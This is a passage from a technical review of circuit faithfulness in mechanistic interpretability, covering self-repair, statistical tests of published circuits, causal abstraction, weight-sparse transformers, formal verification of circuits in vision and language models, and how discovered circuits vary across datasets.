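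*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported the same thing for whole attention layers. When one layer was removed, a later one appeared to take over its function. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the backup in that study made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving 30% for an experimenter to detect.

The most systematic early measurements come from Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They start from a head's direct effect, which is how much the head's own output raises the logit of the correct next word, and define

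self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and patching it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair when they patched single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. On some words the later components overcorrected, so removing a useful head improved the prediction.

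Part of the effect, possibly 30%, comes from LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S is the divisor before patching and S′ the divisor after,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

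If the original logit is 10, patching removes all of a head's direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale makes the measured effect more than a third smaller than the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed what it does.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separated the sources of repair more finely than earlier work, using GPT-2 XL. With ten heads set to zero, repair came to 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from changes in the remaining heads and MLP blocks. The rest came from normalisation and from heads that normally suppress a word the model is about to predict. These heads have less to suppress once the prediction weakens.

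Backup heads have also become easier to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by how much their importance grows when the three name movers are ablated. This score ranked a known backup above an ordinary head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when each head was patched alone in the intact model.

It is less clear what backups do in the intact model. If they stay idle until something breaks, a circuit for normal behaviour could reasonably omit them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are at work all along. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and in each model they found one or two "core" neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They then turned the core's signal down gradually instead of deleting it. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal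 for the opposite verdict. A later component's contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A component with a negative γ acts as a counterweight to the core. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the component lowers the verdict's score by 1 in the intact model and raises it by 1 once the core's signal is gone. To an experimenter who compared only the intact model with a deletion, the component would seem to start compensating for the loss, even though the way it responds to the core never changed.

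Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights. The straight line holds only between λ = 1 and λ = −1. The proportions may not carry over to other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 for promoting or suppressing words for true and false. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited, much less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported, though the tasks differed.

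If this account is right for a given backup, the component already affects the output in normal operation, so a circuit that omits it is missing part of the mechanism. In that case, Wang and colleagues seem to have been right to include the backup heads, even though doing so worsened the match in average output.

### Hypothesis tests on published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned ideas like these into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

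- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: after the experimenter patches the circuit, the scores of what is left should be statistically unrelated to the scores of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

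They applied these to six circuits. Two come from transformers compiled from known programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of "x" characters. Researchers found the other four in trained models: the indirect object, greater-than and docstring circuits, and an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
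|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass the tests. Both circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, or a fifth of the indirect object circuit's, has little effect on faithfulness.

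The equivalence test is an odd measure of how well a circuit matches the model, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every input fails, but one that scores 5 above it on half of the inputs and 5 below it on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one.

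Shi and colleagues added two easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits matched the model better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits with 30%. Patching any of the four did more damage than patching a random circuit of the same size drawn from its complement. These circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though most of them fail the ideal tests. However, when the patched values came from corrupted prompts, patching the entire model did less damage on the indirect object and greater-than tasks than patching only the circuit. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

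In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores favour the better of two circuits. They took four published circuits from language models and ten from small models with known mechanisms, and made same-size variants by swapping some components for others. They then ranked the variants by KL divergence and by how often each gave the model's answer on new prompts, and compared the two rankings.

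When patching used resampled values, the worse of two variants got the better KL score in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs for the four published circuits. When patching used zeros, this rose to 53.4% for the greater-than circuit. In one of the small models, the worse circuit got the better score under zero patching in 71.7% of comparisons between the known mechanism and a variant, and it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit.

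Geng and colleagues attribute this to "context distortion", in which patching the complement changes the inputs that the circuit's components receive. A circuit's score therefore depends partly on how well it works with those unusual inputs. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, the preference reversed in 96. They had chosen both the cases and the signals, so this shows that distortion can cause these errors but not how often it does. Their measure of behaviour also runs each circuit with resampled values in its complement, so it doesn't directly measure mechanism either.

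### Causal abstraction

The tests so far mostly check whether a component belongs in the circuit. Causal abstraction also tests the role a researcher assigns to it. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues developed this approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The basic experiment is the interchange intervention, a form of resample patching in which the algorithm is used to predict the network's output. The researcher copies the value of a network part from a run on one input into a run on another, makes the same change to the matching variable in the algorithm, and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which they agree.

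Suppose the algorithm for indirect objects has a variable P for the position of the repeated name, and outputs the name in the other position. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", P is 2 and the answer is "Mary". In "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", P is 1 and the answer is "Tom". Copying P from the second prompt into the first makes the algorithm output "John". If patching the components that supposedly hold P also makes the network output "John", that is good evidence that they do hold it, because "John" is the right answer to neither prompt and a patch that only carried over the second prompt's answer would have produced "Tom".

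Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on the heads that detect the repeated name. Patching in values from sentences with a different position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Values from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. This means the heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself.

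A variable may correspond to a direction across many neurons rather than to a single head or neuron, so researchers also search for a subspace, meaning a set of such directions, and patch only the part of the activation that lies in it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that this can produce an illusion. For example, suppose a network turns an input x into three hidden neurons with values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third neuron, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0.

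Patching the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1) and the output from 1 to 3. The output now matches that of a run with x = 3, so a researcher would conclude that this direction carries x. But the patch used the variation in the disconnected first neuron to switch on the dormant second one. Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in real language models, in tasks that involve identifying indirect objects and recalling facts. They did not reject subspace patching altogether, and gave an example for indirect objects where it worked because earlier circuit analysis had indicated where to look.

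In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and correct. They also argue that the illusions in real models come from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The reply weakens the case that such illusions are common, but the direction in the three-neuron example is still a wrong explanation, even though patching it produces the right output. Checking whether the patched state occurs on real inputs would catch this case, since the second neuron is 0 on all of them.

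*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general challenge. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a variable to correspond to a simple direction, so a researcher could use any function, however complicated, to translate between activations and variables. Sutter and colleagues prove that if this function is unrestricted, any network can be aligned with any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. One of these assumptions is that different inputs lead to different hidden states. This matters because a powerful enough translation can then recover the whole input from the hidden state and work out the variable itself. In their experiments, such translations reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, even though these models cannot do the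 task.

The obvious reply is to allow only simple translations, and most published work uses linear ones. This blocks the proof, but the results then depend on the assumption that networks store information linearly, which is not part of causal abstraction. A circuit made of whole heads or neurons is less exposed to the problem, because the researcher patches the components directly and trains no translation. The researcher still has some freedom in choosing which components to keep, and a lot of freedom when searching over many thousands of small ones.

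### Weight-sparse transformers

The smallest circuits found so far for language tasks come from models designed to have small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do the task with everything else fixed at its mean over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

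One of these circuits, with only 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another encodes their type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary, and found that patching them severely damaged the full model's performance. In addition, they used a circuit to predict mistakes. The model computes how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a "bracket" signal over the text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than a low loss, because the prediction was about the whole model on inputs that the search had not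 used.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022. Causal scrubbing requires that any two values that supposedly mean the same thing be interchangeable. It also requires that the circuit still work when a supposedly irrelevant component is set to any value it takes on ordinary data, not only its mean. Gao and colleagues defend mean patching by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it.

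*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives reasons to doubt this. Its author trained small two-layer models on children's stories, and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. The author then looked for differences between the circuits and the full models:

- Nodes changed roles. In one circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not.
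- A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" attended equally to every word, although the same head in the full model focused on the name.
- Circuits generalised differently. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right word ("him") matches the gender of the first name. The search used only prompts with one male and one female name, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender worked just as well. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found only this second rule. They failed when both names had the same gender, where the full model gave the right word a probability of 81%.
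- The search even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task.

The nonsense circuit is the most striking result, but the first three bear more directly on mechanism because those circuits do tasks that the full model also does, and do them differently. The nonsense circuit shows that a search which rewards task performance can create a behaviour by removing components. The full model presumably doesn't continue sentences the way this circuit does, so the circuit would fail a simple comparison of outputs.

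The replication used zero patching, which gave smaller circuits. Its author now thinks mean patching might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. LayerNorm also contributed, because pruning shrinks the residual stream and the final rescaling then amplifies the few nodes that remain. Holding the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in another, so this was not a complete fix.

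These results count against the search method more than against the circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand. A successful prediction about the full model supports the explanation of the bracket circuit, while most circuits from an automated search have no such support.

A reader commenting on the replication suggests that small circuits can look so good because the search can delete important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which excluded nodes to patch and which to leave running, with the aim of maximizing the loss. A circuit that depends on such a cancellation would then fail, because the adversary could restore one of the cancelling nodes without the other.

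## Guarantees against changes in inputs and in patched values

The tests described so far run a circuit on a finite list of inputs and patched values, so a circuit can pass them and still disagree with its model in a case that nobody tried. At ICLR 2026, Hadad and colleagues presented work that replaced part of this testing with proof. They adapted neural network verification to compare a circuit with the model it came from. The best-studied use of verification is to show that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer.

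### How a verifier proves a bound

A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a set of outputs that should never occur. The verifier tries to prove that no input in the region leads to such an output, or to find one that does. Most current verifiers use branch-and-bound, which quickly estimates the range of each neuron and splits the problem into cases, as Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*.

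Suppose a network computes two hidden values from a number x, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and outputs their sum. We want to prove that the output stays below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. Each hidden value lies between 0 and 1, which only shows that the sum lies between 0 and 2. That bound is too loose to prove the claim, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is 0 or more, the second hidden value is 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first hidden value is 0 and the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover every x in the range, so the proof is complete.

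Answering a query can take a long time because each ReLU, a neuron of the form max(0, ·), can double the number of cases to check. The general problem is NP-complete. One of the networks below has only 24 ReLUs, but they allow 16.8 million combinations. Good estimates can rule out many of these at once, but not always enough, so researchers set a time limit, and a query can end with the answer "unknown".

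Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN and took some of their settings from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest edition.

### Input-robust circuits

A circuit C is input-robust if

|C(z | a) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within ε of some x_j

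The inputs x_1 to x_k are the images the researcher starts from, and z is any input near one of them. The radius ε is the most that any single pixel may change. As before, G(z) is the full model's output and C(z | a) is the circuit's output with the complement held at the values a. The tolerance δ is the largest gap allowed between the two outputs.

The general definition also allows other distance measures and outputs with many numbers. In their main experiments with classifiers, Hadad and colleagues compared only the logit of the correct class, and they set the complement to zero. If the model gives the correct class a logit of 9 and δ is 2, the circuit must give it a logit between 7 and 11. The circuit's logit must also be within 2 of the model's at every other point in the region, where the model's logit may not be 9.

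An ordinary verifier handles one network, but this definition involves two. Hadad and colleagues join them in what they call a siamese encoding. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full model, feed the same input to both, and fix the complement in the copy at a. For a classifier with ten classes, the joint network has 20 outputs, ten from each part. The verifier then checks whether the two logits for the correct class can ever differ by more than δ.

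Sharing the input between the network and the circuit lets the verifier account for how their outputs vary together. In the earlier example, the network outputs x + 10·max(0, x − 0.5), and the circuit keeps only the first term. For x between 0.3 and 0.5, both outputs lie between 0.3 and 0.5. These ranges alone would allow a gap of up to 0.2, but the gap is zero for every x in this interval. With x_1 = 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.5, the circuit is input-robust up to a radius of 0.15. At any larger radius, the region includes inputs above 0.55, where the missing term exceeds the tolerance.

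### Patching-robust circuits

An input-robust circuit comes with a guarantee for one set of patched values. The definition of a patching-robust circuit reverses the roles. The input stays fixed and the patched values vary:

|C(x_j | a(z)) − G(x_j)| ≤ δ for every x_j and every z in Z

Here a(z) is the set of values that the complement takes when the full model runs on an input z from the region Z. The guarantee therefore covers every combination of patched values that the model produces on some input in Z. It does not cover arbitrary combinations, such as all zeros, unless an input in Z produces them.

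To check this, Hadad and colleagues again build a joint network with two parts. One runs the full model on z. The other runs the circuit on x_j, with extra connections that copy the complement's values from the first part. The verifier varies z, keeps x_j fixed except for a negligible margin of 0.00001, and compares the circuit's output with the model's precomputed output on x_j. A three-part version can certify both kinds of robustness in one query.

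Like ACDC, the search deletes components greedily, working backwards from the output. The certified version deletes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit is still robust. If a query times out, the component stays, so a certified circuit may be larger than necessary.

### Results on four vision models

The experiments used four small vision models. The model for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has fully connected layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons, which makes 34 components, although the paper also gives the number as 31. The other three models are convolutional, and their components are filters. The classifier of German traffic signs (GTSRB) has 48, the classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) has 72, and TaxiNet, which uses pictures of a runway to estimate a number for steering a taxiing aircraft, has 8.

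For each classifier, Hadad and colleagues drew at least 100 batches of three test images from the same class that the model had classified correctly. For TaxiNet, they drew batches of three images on which its prediction error was small. They searched for one circuit per batch. Each circuit accounts for the model's output on three images, for example three pictures of a seven, and on near-copies of them. They did not test whether it also works for other sevens.

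They compared certified circuits with "sampled" ones, found by a search that checked the gap only on the three images. The verifier then checked whether each sampled circuit was input-robust over the same region.

| Model | Radius ε | Tolerance δ | Sampled: size | Sampled: share that held | Certified: size | Certified: time per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
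| GTSRB | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All of the certified circuits held, as they had to, because the search deletes nothing without a proof. The informative results are that most sampled circuits failed on some image that looks almost identical to the original, and that a few extra components were enough to remove every such failure. On MNIST, the certified circuits included on average 4.1 neurons that were not in the sampled ones, and were missing 0.8 that were.

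Sampled searches took less than half a second, while certified searches took minutes, with a limit of 45 seconds on the case-splitting stage of each query. Hadad and colleagues left out the 1% to 5% of batches for which the verifier could not decide whether the sampled circuit held. Elsaleh and colleagues achieved speedups of up to 1.9 times on other tasks by reusing work between queries, but their method would need some extension to work for circuit search. Successive queries in a circuit search differ only slightly, but each deletion changes the joint network, and the method requires the network to stay the same.

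A guarantee over a larger radius requires a larger circuit. On TaxiNet, certified circuits contained 6.1 of the 8 filters at a radius of 0.001 and 7.9 at 0.01. On MNIST, they grew from 14.5 of the 34 neurons at 0.005 to 28.8 at 0.05. At the larger radii, the guarantee is strong, but the circuit is nearly the whole network and reveals little about which parts matter.

### Why so few sampled circuits held

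The 19.2% for MNIST is the share of sampled circuits that stay within the tolerance for every image in the region. A circuit counts as a failure if it exceeds the tolerance at even one point, whether the gap there is 2.01 or 20. The figure therefore does not measure how often a circuit would match the model on randomly altered images.

The baseline was also weak. It tested three images and none of their near-copies, so it could freely delete a neuron that matters only for the near-copies. The greedy procedure makes this worse because it keeps deleting as long as the gap on the three images stays within 2.0. It can easily stop with a gap of 1.9 on one of them, and a tiny change to that image may then push the gap above 2.0. A fairer baseline would also test altered images during the search, including ones that an attack algorithm had chosen to widen the gap. Searching with a tolerance of 1.5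 and then checking the result against 2.0 would take less computation. Hadad and colleagues tried neither, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 19.2% and 100% depends on using a verifier. Only a verifier can supply the proof, but much simpler methods might produce circuits that rarely or never fail.

The choice of criterion matters as well. Hadad and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with two other criteria, again at a radius of 0.01:

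| Criterion | Sampled: size | Sampled: share that held | Certified: size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class's logit within 2.0 of the model's | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| At least half of the winner's original lead over the runner-up remains | 5.2 | 73.0% | 12.0 |
| Every logit within 4.0 of the model's | 25.6 | 6.0% | 28.1 |

Nearly three quarters of the sampled circuits met the criterion closest to "gives the same answer", with only about five neurons each. Many of the failures in the main experiment may therefore be changes in the size of a logit that would not have changed the predicted digit. The main criterion is lenient in another way, because a certified circuit can leave out anything whose effect stays within the tolerance. A shift of 2 in one logit multiplies the odds between two classes by e², or about 7.4, and the tolerance of 5 for traffic signs allows a factor of 148.

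Whether a worst-case test is appropriate depends on what the circuit is for. A researcher who wants to know how a model usually recognises a seven can reasonably ignore a failure on one pattern of pixel changes that no camera or pen would produce. The percentile bounds of Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso are more relevant to that researcher, provided the samples come from realistic inputs. An auditor who uses the circuit to predict the model's behaviour on inputs that someone else chooses needs a worst-case test.

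A worst-case failure can also point to a specific part that a circuit is missing, which is more useful than a low average score. In one example from CIFAR-10, a certified circuit for a picture of a bird contained a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. Much of the change that an attack made to the picture was below the bird's outline. The three filters that both circuits shared responded negatively or hardly at all in that area, while the extra filter responded strongly and positively. Hadad and colleagues suggest that this filter may stabilise the circuit there, but they did not test this by removing it from the model, and the example is a single picture.

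### Patched values from near-copies

The patching experiments compared certified circuits with circuits found by zero patching and mean patching. For every circuit, the verifier then checked patching robustness.

| Model | Radius ε | Tolerance δ | Zero patching: size, share that held | Mean patching: size, share that held | Certified: size | Certified: time per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
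| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 min |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 min |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 min |

Time-outs were more common here. They removed 2% of the batches for TaxiNet, 6.2% for GTSRB, 12% for MNIST and 31% for CIFAR-10. Because of these time-outs, the share of zero-patched circuits that held on CIFAR-10 could be from 32% to 63%. The CIFAR-10 circuits also contain about 65 of the 72 filters, so they barely narrow down where the computation happens.

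In the MNIST row, the certified circuits have the strongest guarantee in the table, yet they are the smallest, with 17.0 neurons against 20.0 for zero patching. This odd result comes from the choice of patched values. The definition allows any region Z, but these experiments used a small ball around the same image the circuit runs on, so the neurons outside the circuit received values from near-copies of that image. When the circuit runs on a seven, for example, every neuron outside it still has almost exactly the value it has for that seven.

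When the radius shrinks to zero, the only z left in the region is the image x itself. The patched values a(z) are then the values that the complement already has on x, so every component of the circuit receives the same inputs as in the full model. The circuit's output therefore equals G(x) whichever components it contains, and every circuit passes at any tolerance, including the empty circuit.

The empty circuit also shows what the test measures at larger radii. If every component receives its value from z, the output is simply the model's output on z. The empty circuit is therefore patching-robust exactly when

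|G(z) − G(x)| ≤ δ for every z in the region

This condition concerns only how stable the model's output is around x and doesn't identify which components produce that output. For a continuous network, the condition always holds within some radius, which may be very small.

A model with two components shows how this affects circuit size. Component A computes 3x, B computes 2x, and the model outputs their sum. The image is x = 1 and the tolerance is 0.5. A component outside the circuit can be off by up to its slope times ε, so the largest gap is 5ε for the empty circuit, 2ε for the circuit containing only A, and 3ε for the circuit containing only B.

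| Radius ε | Gap: empty circuit | Gap: A only | Gap: B only | Smallest circuit that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | empty |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.3 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | A and B |

The model computes its output in the same way in all three rows. The circuit grows only because the experimenter chose a larger radius.

The published results show the same pattern. On MNIST, patching-robust circuits grew from 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 17.0 at 0.01 and 23.2 at 0.05. On TaxiNet, they grew from 4.6 filters at 0.005 to 7.1 at 0.05. Some growth would be reasonable under any test, since a circuit must hold over a larger region, and input-robust circuits grow too. But as the radius shrinks, the patching-robustness test becomes one that every circuit passes, whereas the input-robustness test becomes ordinary zero patching on the original images,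 which a circuit can still fail.

Results on MNIST support this. At the same radius (0.01) and tolerance (0.5), input-robust circuits needed 22.0 neurons and patching-robust circuits needed 17.0. Setting a neuron's value to zero removes what it contributes to recognising the digit, but almost all of that contribution remains if the replacement value comes from a slightly altered copy of the image. So a patching-robust circuit can leave out a neuron that is essential for recognising a seven, as long as small pixel changes hardly affect that neuron's value.

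In a separate experiment on minimality, Hadad and colleagues certified both kinds of robustness together for single MNIST images, with a radius of 0.01 for inputs, 0.012 for patched values, and a tolerance of 2.0. One run deleted all the components, leaving an empty circuit. They call the case rare, say that the condition "held vacuously", and exclude it from the results. But the empty circuit was a correct answer to the query, because the model's logit for that image never varied by more than 2 within the region. Excluding it also doesn't remove less extreme cases, where a circuit of three neurons may pass because the other 31 hardly change.

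The guarantee still has some value. At the radii in the experiments, the average circuit was far from empty, so the test ruled out many deletions. It finds components that turn small changes in the image into large changes in the output, and a circuit missing such a component would poorly predict the model's behaviour under attack. A large share of the zero-patched and mean-patched circuits were fragile in this way, and at a radius of 0.05 on MNIST only 1.2% of them were robust.

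Choosing Z to be a set of small balls around images of other digits would repair most of the problem, and the definition already allows it. The complement would then carry information about a three, for example, while the circuit processes a seven. At radius zero the test would be ordinary resample patching, which circuits do sometimes fail, and at larger radii the proof would extend it to all near-copies of those images. Enlarging the ball around the original image would not work well. Handwritten digits usually differ from black to white in at least some pixels, so a ball around a seven that contains a three must let every pixel vary over almost its full range, and it would consist mostly of noise. Using small balls around other digits would probably require larger circuits and might be harder to certify, and nobody has reported results for it yet.

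### Verification in language models

No one has yet applied the full method of Hadad and colleagues to language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, from August 2026, still describes this line of work as confined to small models, because verification is hard to scale to transformers. Attention multiplies activations by each other, which is harder to bound than a ReLU, and errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer. Three papers from 2026 apply parts of the method to models the size of GPT-2, each by narrowing what it certifies.

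Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify the behaviour of attention heads in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, the work closest to the circuits discussed earlier. One of their guarantees is that the token a head attends to most stays the same for every input in a small region around a prompt. They tested it on two of the duplicate token heads from the indirect object circuit, heads 1 and 10 in GPT-2's first layer, using 60 prompts with a repeated name. On the unaltered prompts, head 10 behaved as expected on all 60 and head 1 on 36. At the smallest radius, 0.0005, head 10 still passed on every prompt, but head 1 passed on only one.

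Part of that failure came from the 24 prompts that head 1 missed before anything was changed. The rest is a real difference between two heads with the same label, but it does not show that head 1 matters less to the circuit. A head can attend steadily to one place without helping with the task. Heads 3 and 4 of the same layer passed together on all 60 prompts at twice the radius, and neither has the duplicate token label. The regions are also too small to contain any prompt with different words, since a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Resample patching, by contrast, swaps in a different sentence.

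The guarantees are weaker in later layers, where the method relies on an error term estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. The result there rests partly on those estimates, not on proof alone. In GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, although random sampling and attacks had found no failure in 90.9%. Each case took about 45 minutes.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certify replacement networks rather than circuits. These networks include the cross-layer transcoders discussed earlier, ordinary transcoders, which approximate a single MLP block, and sparse autoencoders, which reproduce the residual stream from a short list of active "features". Much circuit tracing in large models uses these replacements, and a circuit found this way can't be more faithful to the original model than the replacement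 is.

Their method resembles the siamese encoding. For one layer at a time, they feed the same input to the MLP block and its transcoder, subtract the outputs, and use a verifier to bound the difference. The bound covers the activations that arise when synonyms replace words in a sentence. They also use an attack to search for the largest difference. The true worst case lies between the attack's result and the verifier's bound, so the gap between them limits how much of a large bound can be due to the verifier's imprecision. For GPT-2, both the attack's result and the bound rose in later layers, so the transcoders get worse there. Training a sparse autoencoder to reduce the verifier's bound lowered that bound at layer 6 by about 90%.

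Ladner and Althoff describe a problem similar to the empty circuit. If the only measure were how many of a replacement's active features survive a change of wording, a replacement that always activated the same features would get a perfect score while explaining nothing about the model. They therefore also bound the replacement's mismatch with the model. Even after the special training, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features provably survived. They attribute this partly to the model itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the mildest paraphrases. A guarantee for the entire model would require the outputs of each layer's certified region to fit inside the next layer's region, but at layer 6 the regions are still about five times too small.

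Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, does obtain a verified circuit in a model of GPT-2's size, but had to rebuild the model to do so. He trained a variant with simpler attention and activation functions, then removed its normalisation layers. The task was to close a quotation with the right kind of mark, single or double. Ordinary circuit search repeatedly fell just short of exact agreement. A 17-edge circuit for quotation marks missed one prompt in 512. On a similar task with brackets, a circuit that was perfect on 256 prompts got 247 of 256 new ones right, and the next circuit, found by searching on 512 prompts, got 255 of 256. Only a circuit with all 144 attention heads was perfect on the last set.

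Somani then replaced the attention pattern of a head with a short program and retrained only that head's remaining weights. The result is a circuit with three edges, from the embedding through the first MLP block and the program head to the logits. It provably gives the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The part of the proof that covers a continuous region concerns only the last step. If m is the lead of the correct mark's logit, and u and v are the output weights of the two marks, the choice withstands any change to the final residual stream of up to

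m / Σ|u_i − v_i|

per coordinate. A lead of 3 and a sum of 150 would give a radius of 0.02. The smallest radius over the 1,280 prompts was 0.015. Before that last step, the proof covers each listed prompt separately, and no region around it.

Somani says that the proof applies to the rebuilt model, not the one he started from. Within the circuit, every edge is necessary, and deleting any of them changes the answer on 640 prompts. But he also found that in the model before the program was installed, zeroing both the original head and a second one that the search had selected left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct. The model already had another route to the right quotation mark for 98% of the prompts, and that route was still there after Somani had verified the circuit.

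## Guarantees against changes in the examples used for discovery

The proofs described so far cover changes to a finished circuit's inputs or patched values. They don't show whether the search would have found the same circuit from different examples. If swapping a few prompts for equally good ones changes the circuit, then the circuit partly depends on which prompts the researcher happened to choose.

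### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with and without instruction tuning. The tasks were indirect objects, greater-than, and subject-verb agreement, which requires choosing between singular and plural verbs. For each task they made 100 datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random from the original set with repeats allowed. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts.

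They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two ten-edge circuits that share eight edges score 8/12, or 0.67. Two that share five score 0.33.

| Task | Model | Bootstrapped prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
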